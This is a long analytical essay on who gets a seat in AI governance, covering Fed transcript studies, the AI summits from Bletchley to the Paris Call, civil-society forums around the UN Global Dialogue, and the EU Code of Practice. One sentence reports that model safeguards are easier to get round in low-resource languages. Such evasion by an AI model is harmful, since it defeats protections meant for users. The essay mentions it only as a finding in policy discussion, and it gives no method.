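*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) models committee members who care about their reputations, and tests the model on a new dataset of what members said in meetings. Votes alone would understate disagreement, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. In the mid-1990s, they disagreed about interest rates roughly 30% of the time in discussion, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade and Stasavage found that members became more reluctant to voice disagreement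 once they knew the transcripts would be published.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of publicity as well as costs. They used software to identify the topics in transcripts of 149 meetings from Greenspan's time as chairman. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, for the 19 members who were serving when it happened. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the later discussion of policy, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal.

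| Change in a member's average contribution | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures, and in the policy discussion they interrupted and questioned one another less. This looks a lot like what Greenspan had feared, but the comparison has weaknesses. After 1993 the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short remarks. The economy also changed, which changed what members had to discuss.

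Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newcomers have more reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. In the discussion of the economy, they cited more data and covered more topics than before, relative to the veterans, which suggests they prepared harder. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent, which suggests publicity also made them more timid.

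Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after the change, especially over Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. That is a reasonable reading, although members may take up a colleague's topic without making a better decision about interest rates.

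Hansen and colleagues' results also qualify the finding about dissent. When they compared all 19 members before and after 1993, their estimate of how likely a member was to voice dissent hardly changed. They found the drop only when they compared newcomers with veterans. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Meade and Stasavage used a different measure, but the effect on candour may have been concentrated among newcomers, who had the most to prove.

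Fed officials speak for themselves, but treaty negotiators follow instructions from home and so have less room to conform or dissent. Observers in the room are also more intimidating than a transcript published five years later. A company that hears a small country propose strict liability for AI can threaten that afternoon to take its investment elsewhere. The Fed studies are therefore weak evidence about the effect of live observers, and may well understate how much they inhibit people.

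Opening the formal sessions might also just move the bargaining elsewhere. Greenspan used to visit the Fed's other governors individually in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. Diplomats have even more places to talk, and the treaty's drafters were already holding informal meetings online.

The benefit the Fed got from publicity might apply more easily to treaty talks. Delegations would have a reason to prepare better arguments if they knew the record would eventually be public, and a government that wanted companies exempted would have to put its reasons on that record. A delay like the Fed's would still let negotiators bargain in private, but five years could be too long for a treaty. If governments released the drafting record soon after signature, national parliaments could see who had asked for the clause on companies, and why, before voting on ratification.

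## AI summits: who was invited and what it changed

Governments kept companies out of the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but at the AI summits they held in the same years, they seated the heads of the largest AI companies alongside presidents and prime ministers.

Governments use summits to discuss what the problems are, sign declarations and collect promises from companies, but a summit can't pass a law. Attending one therefore gives an AI developer little say over the wording of any law, though it may give the company a good deal of say over which problems leaders discuss or put off.

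### Six guest lists

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. The last two meetings in the table were separate from this series. One was a working lunch at the G7 summit in Evian, France, and the other was a one-day conference in Dublin.

| Meeting | AI companies | Who was outside or at the edge | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Executives in a meeting of about 100 people | Most civil-society groups | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; plans for governments to test new models |
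| Seoul, May 2024 | Executives joined national leaders online | Workers and the wider public, according to critics | Safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Executives at the main summit | Civil-society groups, which had only restricted access to the main summit | Declaration without the US and UK; large investment pledges |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chief executives at the main events | Civil-society groups, on the day the chief executives came | Voluntary declaration by more than 90 countries |
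| Evian, June 2026 | Heads of nine AI companies due at lunch | No campaigners among the reported guests | Discussion that later fed into the Paris Call |
| Dublin, October 2026 | Most of the speakers, along with other businesses | Civil-society groups and academics, absent from the programme | Dublin Declaration |

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that attendance grew from 100 people at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in India. The India summit was the first to admit people without an invitation.

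Critics of the companies did not gain similar access to the main discussions. According to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, few civil-society groups got into Bletchley. France included them in a steering committee and working groups but restricted access to the main summit. India put civil-society sessions in the official programme but kept the groups out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. Security could explain a smaller audience that day, but India still admitted the executives.

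The Evian guests included company heads with products to sell. Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and six smaller companies were attending. A week earlier, the Trump administration had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had suspended them for everybody. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to diversify. The official theme of the lunch was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, but Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, was evidently also there to seek business. He said his company's aim at the G7 was to extend its partnerships to all the member countries.

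### What only a developer can promise

The best reason to invite developers to summits is that only they can make certain promises. A minister can promise to fund a testing institute, but unless a law compels developers to cooperate, only they can promise to hand over an unreleased model, publish the safety policy their engineers follow, or report that they have lost control of a model. A request from a head of government at a summit covered by the press is presumably harder to refuse than a letter from an official.

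Seoul is the most useful test, because the promises there were fairly specific and one of them had a deadline. Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to:

- publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit;
- set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
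- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds;
- explain how outsiders, such as governments and independent researchers, take part in assessing the risks.

The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

The British and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the summit, announced the commitments. Britain had wanted something similar since before Bletchley, when it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. But three developers had already published such frameworks on their own: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. The governments were asking the whole industry for roughly what its leaders had already volunteered. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, experts and civil-society groups called for mandatory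 commitments at the time of Seoul.

The companies have a mixed record on their Seoul promises. By the Paris summit or soon after, about a dozen of the then 20 signatories had published a framework. One of them, xAI, published only a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and didn't publish safety information about it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and the company replied that it was keeping them.

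Publishing a safety framework is also the easiest promise to check. A company's claim that a model is below its risk threshold is harder to check, because the company has usually chosen the threshold and run many of the tests itself, and the governments gave nobody the job of checking. Hickok and colleagues pointed out in April 2026 that there was still no system for tracking promises from one summit to the next, so as of late 2026 there is no official tally of who has kept which promise. Publication has also become a poorer measure of what the Seoul summit achieved, because a California law has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026.

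Still, the number of published frameworks rose from three to about a dozen in under a year, which is decent evidence that inviting the companies achieved something. Some of them would probably have published without a summit, though it is hard to say which.

It's less clear that the companies had to attend the rest of the summit for this to happen. The document they signed was separate from the governments' declarations, and the hosts could have asked for it at a meeting held only for that purpose.

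### Investment announcements and the change of subject

France did little to mark the Seoul deadline. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that presentations on companies' safety frameworks were hastily organised in hotels around the city, while a new international scientific report on AI safety was discussed in a back room. RUSI complains that the summit "excised" risk and gave little attention even to harms that AI was already causing.

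The investment announcements got much more attention. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports that at India's summit the Indian conglomerate Reliance announced about $110 billion for data centres over seven years.

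Announcements like these could well draw attention away from safety. A president who has just welcomed a company's data centre has less reason to criticise the company, and journalists have limited space. But the hosts wanted the announcements at least as much as the companies did. Macron knew without being lobbied that investment in France would be popular.

The companies' presence can't by itself explain why safety faded, because they were also at Bletchley, which focused on safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change from Bletchley to Paris as a move from an exclusive focus on safety towards getting people to use AI. The United States had a new government by then, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned the Paris audience that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Soon afterwards the EU dropped a proposed law on compensation for people harmed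 by AI. That decision suited many companies, but the timing alone does not show that the summit caused it.

Critics also worry about who defines the terms of the debate. Alanoca and Okolo cite the journalist Karen Hao, who argued in India that AI companies were taking control of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". She said that when OpenAI's Sam Altman says he supports regulation, he means something closer to voluntary standards. While in India, Altman also played down AI's energy use by remarking that it takes a lot of energy "to train a human". Alanoca and Okolo argue that such comparisons go unchallenged when civil society is absent. Their own article challenges this one, but it was published weeks later, too late to help ministers who had already gone home.

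### Dublin and the Digital Omnibus

The Dublin summit raised a more immediate problem because Ireland, its host, was also leading the final talks on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, including its data-protection law. Ireland had this role because it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, in which national governments negotiate EU legislation. Supporters of the Omnibus say it simplifies the rules, while critics call it deregulation.

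Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted 45 speaking slots on the programme, 37 of which went to companies and business groups. The other eight went to three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister, three other Irish ministers and one trade unionist. A panel on health care included three drug companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, but nobody from a health authority or a patients' group.

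The trade unionist was added late, after unions complained publicly and Irish lawmakers questioned the minister in charge. The unionist had to share a ten-minute slot with an employers' group.

The Irish government had a straightforward reason for inviting so many executives. Its *International AI Summit* website presents the day as a way to use AI to make Europe more competitive, with trustworthy governance as one of the supporting themes.

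The summit was partly a trade show, but it also dealt with policy. Carolan's *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* (2026) describes a former EU commissioner asking executives from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. The government also launched the Dublin Declaration, a six-point statement on trusted, safe and sovereign AI. In *Dublin declares AI is a good thing* (2026), Kitson expected those six points to be the one thing people remembered about the summit.

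Microsoft and Apple paid about 40% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, so Ireland would have had reasons to please technology companies even if none of their executives had come. An Irish official chairing the omnibus talks might lean towards the companies' view without having spoken to anyone who worked for them.

None of this shows that a company altered the omnibus. To show that, someone would have to find out which negotiators came to Dublin, whom they talked to and which clauses changed afterwards. Even the first step was difficult because the organisers, who expected about 1,500 guests, had not published the guest list in the week before the summit, though doing so would have taken little effort.

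EU leaders took a more balanced approach when they met in Dublin a month later to discuss AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, reports that they were briefed by Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI's dangers. Hearing from both let the leaders learn from a developer without relying on his account alone.

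### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron held a smaller meeting at the Élysée Palace, with many guests on video. Participants included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that companies signed alongside governments.

The organisers' reason for including companies, as stated in the text, is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Eight of the ten companies had been on the guest list at Evian.

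*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

The declaration remained open to new signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not. Verification would let outsiders check whether companies were keeping their promises, though its omission may only reflect an earlier draft.

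Developers that sign the Paris Call promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could plausibly claim to have met that promise by carrying on as before. The signatories also see value in sharing information about incidents faster and in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

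In one firmer promise, developers commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, when outsiders often don't know a model exists. A company can build these shutdown methods, and an inspector could test them.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Seoul commitments set no common limits either, but they had a deadline and required each company to name a level of risk it would refuse to accept. The Paris Call cites and builds on the Seoul commitments, so those promises still stand. But two and a half years later, with far more capable models in use, the governments and companies could have agreed on a shared limit or at least a date for setting one.

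The wording is probably soft partly because the companies were in the room. A pledge needs the consent of whoever makes it, so a developer can ask for a softer clause in return for signing. But governments hedged their own promises too. They "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty, but they do not promise to pass any. The companies at Seoul also accepted a deadline, though they could have refused to sign. And since Google and Meta did not sign even this mild text, a stricter one might have had fewer signatures.

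Governments can reasonably use a voluntary document like this to collect promises, but it's a poor way to set limits. A limit matters most for a company that doesn't want it, and that company can refuse to sign. A law would bind it anyway, so legislators can listen to its objections without needing its agreement.

### No summit without the companies

Developers had a place in all six meetings, so there is no summit without them to compare. The closest comparison is an appeal of 21 September 2026, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in which leaders from more than 20 countries, but not France, called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. But leaders can issue an appeal without securing commitments from anyone, and they may have consulted companies at home first. Birhane and colleagues' count of industry tactics can't settle whether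 excluding developers would change a summit's outcome either.

Comparing how much access each summit gave civil society is not very informative. India's summit admitted far more people than Bletchley's and still produced a voluntary declaration with no means of tracking it. Hickok and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the sessions open to civil-society groups and the ones where governments made decisions. If they are right, the number of critics at a summit is weak evidence of their influence.

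Most of these critics aren't asking governments to exclude the companies. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together, and Alanoca and Okolo want civil-society groups to help design the agenda. The article by Hickok and colleagues has an industry connection, since two of its authors work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. But the request is still sensible, because a developer's claim about energy use or testing costs is more useful to a minister when someone present knows enough to dispute it.

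Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could make the companies' influence easier to see. Officials, researchers and civil-society groups could draft a declaration and publish it before the companies joined the discussion. The hosts could then publish who asked for each later change and why.

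## Civil-society and citizen forums on AI without the companies

Civil-society groups that get little time at official AI meetings can hold their own and decide whether to invite the companies. Many organised around the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025 as an annual discussion open to every member state. The Geneva meeting's two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, produced a summary, but the meeting set no binding rules.

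The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the private sector among the participants, along with delegations from 163 countries, civil society, academics and technical experts, so AI companies could attend. Campaigners who wanted to talk without them had to do so elsewhere.

### Preparing for Geneva

The groups started more than a year ahead, while governments were still negotiating how the Dialogue would work. An early draft put the first meeting in New York. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) objected that this was risky for campaigners from the Global Majority, a term for most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and suggested Geneva. Governments chose Geneva. The letter may have helped, but the UN's AI for Good summit was there the same week, which was a good reason in itself. The second Dialogue will be in New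 York in May 2027.

The chairs then held six months of consultations. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. A small group's paper can easily be overlooked among so many, so it made sense to write jointly.

Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a joint letter sent to the chairs on 16 April. The signatories asked them to:

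- give non-governmental participants at least half the time;
- let those participants and governments answer each other on the spot;
- appoint a civil-society liaison, who might also help with the chairs' summary;
- publish an explanation of how they had dealt with people's contributions;
- arrange help with visas and travel costs, and guard against reprisals.

They did not ask the chairs to keep companies out. In UN usage, non-governmental stakeholders include businesses, so companies would have shared in any extra time.

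CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue* reported more than 40 signatories, while the copy on Derechos Digitales' website names 32. Others probably signed later. Not all the signatories were independent of the industry. The Global Network Initiative, which CADE mentions but the copy omits, isn't a trade association, but its members include big technology companies as well as rights groups and academics.

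The groups got some of what they wanted. APC, an international network that had signed the letter, gave a keynote speech on the second day (APC, 2026). But the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a two-hour plenary segment for governments on the first morning, followed by a one-hour segment with other participants.

### Which meetings the companies missed

None of the organisers in Geneva appears to have formally barred AI companies. The companies were absent from some of the activities because these were run by coalitions they had not joined.

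| Meeting or text | AI companies |
|---|---|
| People's AI Action Plan, United States, July 2025 | Absent: a coalition of critics wrote it |
| Joint letter, April 2026 | None among the 32 names on the published copy |
| UN Global Dialogue, 6–7 July 2026 | Present |
| Citizens' Track roundtable, 7 July 2026 | None among the organisers; no bar announced |
| Multistakeholder convening, 8 July 2026 | Industry present: 17 of 180 people |
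| Read-out by five coalitions, 31 July 2026 | None named as an author |

The People's AI Action Plan was the most openly hostile to the industry. In July 2025, the day before the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a coalition of labour, civil-rights, environmental and consumer groups, including the AI Now Institute, called for a "People's AI Action Plan" instead. The administration's plan promised faster AI development and less regulation, and large developers had lobbied on it and mostly welcomed it. The coalition objected to technology and oil lobbyists writing the rules. Its text was a short statement of demands rather than a full plan. The timing was much better for getting press coverage than for changing the government's plan, which must have been finished by then.

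The Citizens' Track is a proposal to bring ordinary people, rather than the organisations that speak for them, into global AI governance. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and three co-authors, proposes community assemblies around the world. Their conclusions would feed into official meetings through "docking points", formal openings at which a body such as the UN Dialogue would have to hear and consider them. Connected by Data (2026) lists twelve organisers of the launch, including universities, research institutes and campaign groups. They had lost one chance to meet supporters in person when RightsCon, a large digital-rights conference, was cancelled that spring (Davies, 2026, *Citizens' Track on AI Update*).

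The convening on 8 July is a useful contrast because industry attended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 70 people from civil society, 39 from foundations and standards bodies, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 people from industry and 11 from think tanks. Some sessions split into small groups under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Those groups pressed for red lines (bans on unacceptable uses of AI), duties on developers to keep their systems controllable, and ways to hold somebody liable for harm.

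Three weeks later, five coalitions asked for much the same in their joint account of the Dialogue, published as Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Industry's presence evidently hadn't stopped critics from raising their main demands, but this was an easy test because civil-society participants outnumbered industry's four to one. The Chatham House Rule also doesn't stop a company's employee from hearing who said what, and the summary wouldn't show whether anyone kept quiet for that reason.

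Most of these groups do not want companies kept out of official meetings. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 45 organisations and experts asked ITU for strong civil-society representation on a new AI commission. It calls governments and industry "indispensable participants" and objects only to letting them shape the rules alone.

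### What the groups gain by meeting alone

A coalition has to settle its own disagreements before it can bargain. Suppose some members want to ban face recognition in public places and others would accept strict limits. If they debate this in front of a company that sells face recognition, the company learns that limits would satisfy some of them. Businesses protect themselves in the same way, as the International Chamber of Commerce did during the Council of Europe negotiations.

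The five coalitions had differences to settle. Two of them, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had issued a statement that month about a "handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominating AI (summarised in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). Another, MAP-AI, runs meetings that include industry. They agreed on a joint text but did little to set priorities. The read-out contains dozens of requests, from measuring AI's environmental footprint to telling panel speakers about changes two weeks ahead, and a government would have trouble telling which one matters most to the coalitions. Global Partners Digital (2026) and five other groups had done better in April with a submission that named three priorities, including red lines.

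Closed meetings also suit testimony that could get somebody into trouble, such as that of a content moderator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Start-ups have reason to be careful too. Participants at the July convening described how heavily start-ups depend on large technology companies for models, data and computing power. The signatories of the April letter seem to have taken the danger seriously, since they asked for protection against reprisals. But their request covered reprisals from anyone, and campaigners in some countries have more to fear from their government than from a company.

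Keeping companies out helps less when participants depend on them for funding. The director of a think tank funded by an AI company may worry that colleagues will tell the funder what was said, even if nobody from the company is present. Organisers can deal with this better by asking everyone to disclose their funding at the start and by taking sensitive testimony in smaller meetings.

Nobody seems to have measured how much more people say in these forums. The mediation hearings suggest that in private people would share more information but also attack the absent side more.

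### Did any demand reach an official text?

The chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The coalitions had published their read-out, with specific requests for the summary's content, more than five weeks earlier.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the chairs saw agreement emerging. These include two points that campaigners had asked for. The first is that human rights, especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout an AI system's life. The second is that governing AI requires international cooperation and the engagement of non-governmental groups.

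The inclusion of human rights was not guaranteed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined countries' statements and found no reference to human rights in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to them. But human rights were already one of the Dialogue's four official themes, and several governments wanted them in the summary, so the fact that campaigners got the outcome they wanted does not show that they persuaded anyone.

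Red lines did less well. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) called for them just before the meeting, and IISD reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named them among his four priorities when he addressed the Dialogue. Guterres had already spent years calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, so he may not have needed persuading. The four areas of agreement include neither red lines nor the "precautionary approach" that the coalitions wanted as the baseline for all AI development. The chairs instead wrote about weighing AI's opportunities against its risks, which is closer to an ordinary cost-benefit test.

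Some influential people supported the request for money. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister proposed a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil-society groups attend. Finlay runs Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies set up in 2016, so at least one person with ties to the industry supports the idea. The fund would help more critics attend, but it wouldn't ensure that their demands were met.

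All this would be easier to trace if officials explained what they had accepted and rejected, as civil-society groups keep asking them to do. In Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, a letter from before the Paris summit of February 2025, more than 40 signatories asked for a "duty to respond" to their contributions. The April 2026 letter repeated the request in other words. In July, participants at the Geneva convening still complained that nobody could tell how their input affected outcomes.

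### Do like-minded groups talk themselves into extremes?

When a forum excludes companies, most of the people left may already agree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that such groups tend to finish a discussion with more extreme views than they started with, an effect called group polarisation. If five of six people favour a ban, most of the arguments anyone hears will favour one too. The sixth may go along to avoid looking foolish or disloyal, and the others become more confident because everybody seems to agree.

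David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited 63 people into ten groups, five from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs, after screening out people who didn't fit their city's reputation. Participants privately recorded their opinions on an international climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, both before and after their groups discussed the issues and tried to reach a joint position.

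The liberals became more liberal on all three questions and the conservatives more conservative. The biggest change was on the climate treaty, where the Colorado Springs participants moved from near the middle of a ten-point scale, on average, to about 3. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even in the anonymous answers, so people weren't just agreeing out of politeness.

In a Finnish experiment, like-minded groups did not polarise as the Colorado groups had. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä, who reported the experiment in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), surveyed people about immigration, picked out those who were clearly for or against it, and randomly assigned about 200 of them to like-minded or mixed groups. Everyone received background information, and trained moderators ran the discussions under rules that asked people to justify their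 opinions and respect other people's. Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they had talked only to other opponents.

The Finnish discussions differed from the Colorado ones in subject, country, information and moderation, so comparing the two can't show which of these mattered. A later Finnish experiment tested the effect of moderation. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund had like-minded people discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups talked freely, and others had a facilitator and rules. Opinions polarised in the free discussions, while facilitation and rules counteracted the effect.

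In *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (2009), Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond describe a forum on public broadband in California's Silicon Valley whose organisers deliberately recruited from less powerful groups. The participants shared a disadvantage but not necessarily an opinion. They learned about the subject, became more confident about taking part in politics, and considered a range of views without falling into groupthink. They also persuaded outsiders that their conclusions deserved attention. This is a case study with no randomly assigned mixed group for comparison, so it shows that such an enclave can work well but gives little evidence of how often one does.

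These results are fairly consistent. People who already agree are likely to become more extreme when they talk without much structure, but a facilitator, ground rules and balanced information can prevent this. People who share only a disadvantage have more to disagree about from the start. A community assembly like those the Citizens' Track proposes could resemble the Finnish or Californian groups if its organisers run it carefully. A coalition of campaigners drafting a joint statement is much closer to the Colorado groups, because people join it for their opinions and nobody is employed to argue the other side.

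A more extreme opinion isn't always a worse one. People who compare their experiences of a faulty welfare algorithm may rightly conclude that the problem is bigger than any of them had thought. Sunstein accepts that enclaves can help people develop positions that a wider debate would have silenced, but he worries mainly about groups that never expose those positions to anyone else. Campaigners who wrote their demands among themselves and then argued for them at the UN Dialogue, with companies present, partly addressed that concern.

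### Technical mistakes, self-appointed voices and closed doors

Even a well-moderated meeting can get its facts wrong. The read-out's candidates for a ban or moratorium include AI systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Someone would have to decide what counts as meaningful and how to test for it, probably with evidence from the developers. At the red-lines session on 8 July, participants urged policymakers to rely on the harms that human-rights groups had already documented and not to wait for scientific consensus. That approach is sensible for harms that have already happened, but it is a poor way to set a limit on a capability that hardly anyone outside the companies has measured.

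However, people outside the companies have technical knowledge too. One session at the July convening covered the finding that a model's safeguards are much easier to get round in languages with little training data. A developer that tests mainly in English could miss this, while a researcher in Nairobi or Dhaka might run into it quickly. Campaigners can also invite engineers who don't work for a developer, and then publish a draft for companies to correct.

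The complaint that nobody chose these organisations is harder to answer. Their staff tend to be people who can afford a week in Geneva, or whose funders can. The five coalitions themselves said that the Dialogue had heard too little from women and Indigenous Peoples. Community assemblies would partly remedy this, but the Citizens' Track is still mostly a project of professionals. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes the 8 July workshop on putting the track into practice as a meeting of "practitioners, funders, and advocates".

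The white paper also says there is clear evidence that participation builds legitimacy and makes governance more resistant to capture. Its supporting case book, described in the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), covers more than 80 exercises with over 200,000 participants in more than 95 countries. This is strong evidence that ordinary people will discuss AI when asked, but weaker evidence about capture, since companies have little reason to capture an assembly whose advice anyone can ignore. The 280 or so organisations involved in the exercises also included some from industry, so the case book as a whole can't show what happens when companies stay away.

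The residents' board in Cambridge reported to a council that was already going to vote on DNA research, but no official body is waiting for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly on AI. The docking points are so far only a proposal. The next opportunities are the 2027 Dialogue, whose chairs will come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and the AI summit in Geneva. The summit may be the better prospect because the Swiss foreign ministry helped to pay for the Citizens' Track at the start, although it is a little awkward for a project about public power to depend on the host government's goodwill. A docking point would also need a rule that officials must reply, because otherwise summit organisers could let an assembly speak briefly and then move on without responding.

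## The EU Code of Practice: separate workshops for AI companies

Independent experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2024 and 2025. AI companies could talk to those experts privately, in separate meetings that civil-society groups could not attend. In Geneva, by contrast, campaigners organised meetings that AI companies did not join.

The code fills in details that the EU's AI Act leaves open. The Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late, so these duties were rather vague. Developers that sign the code can show that they obey the Act by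 following it, while those that refuse have to prove compliance in some other way.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists independence, including the absence of financial interests, among the grounds for choosing them. The 13 split into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

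Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting in September 2024. Participants could comment on each draft at working-group meetings or in writing. The drafters began with 427 submissions from a public consultation. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records another 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Drafts appeared in November, December and March, and the final text followed on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

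Giving the drafting to outsiders took a good deal of control away from the companies. Online platforms and advertisers had written the EU's first code on disinformation, in 2018, themselves. The AI Act would have allowed something closer to that, since, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, it gives model providers the leading role in preparing a code and everyone else a supporting one. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market.)

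### The Commission's reason and the critics' evidence

The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies the separate meetings on the grounds that providers were the code's main addressees and so should be able to discuss it directly with the drafters. The discussions would follow the Chatham House Rule, and the AI Office would send general minutes to all participants.

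This is a reasonable argument for hearing the companies, whose engineers would have to carry out whatever the code required, but a weaker one for hearing them separately, because authors whose books went into the training data and people whom a biased model might harm also had a lot at stake.

The most detailed criticism is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. The groups interviewed insiders, many anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers. They found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops, while about 350 other approved organisations had no access.

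Those organisations still had the working-group meetings, but could do little in them. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could react with emojis, but could not unmute themselves or type comments. One writers' representative, who never got a full list of participants, wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

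| | Model providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Working-group meetings | Yes | Yes |
| Written comments on drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Workshops with the drafters | At least four rounds, starting before the first draft | One for civil society, after the third draft |
| Full final draft before publication | Most of them, reportedly | Not the European Parliament, according to several of its members |

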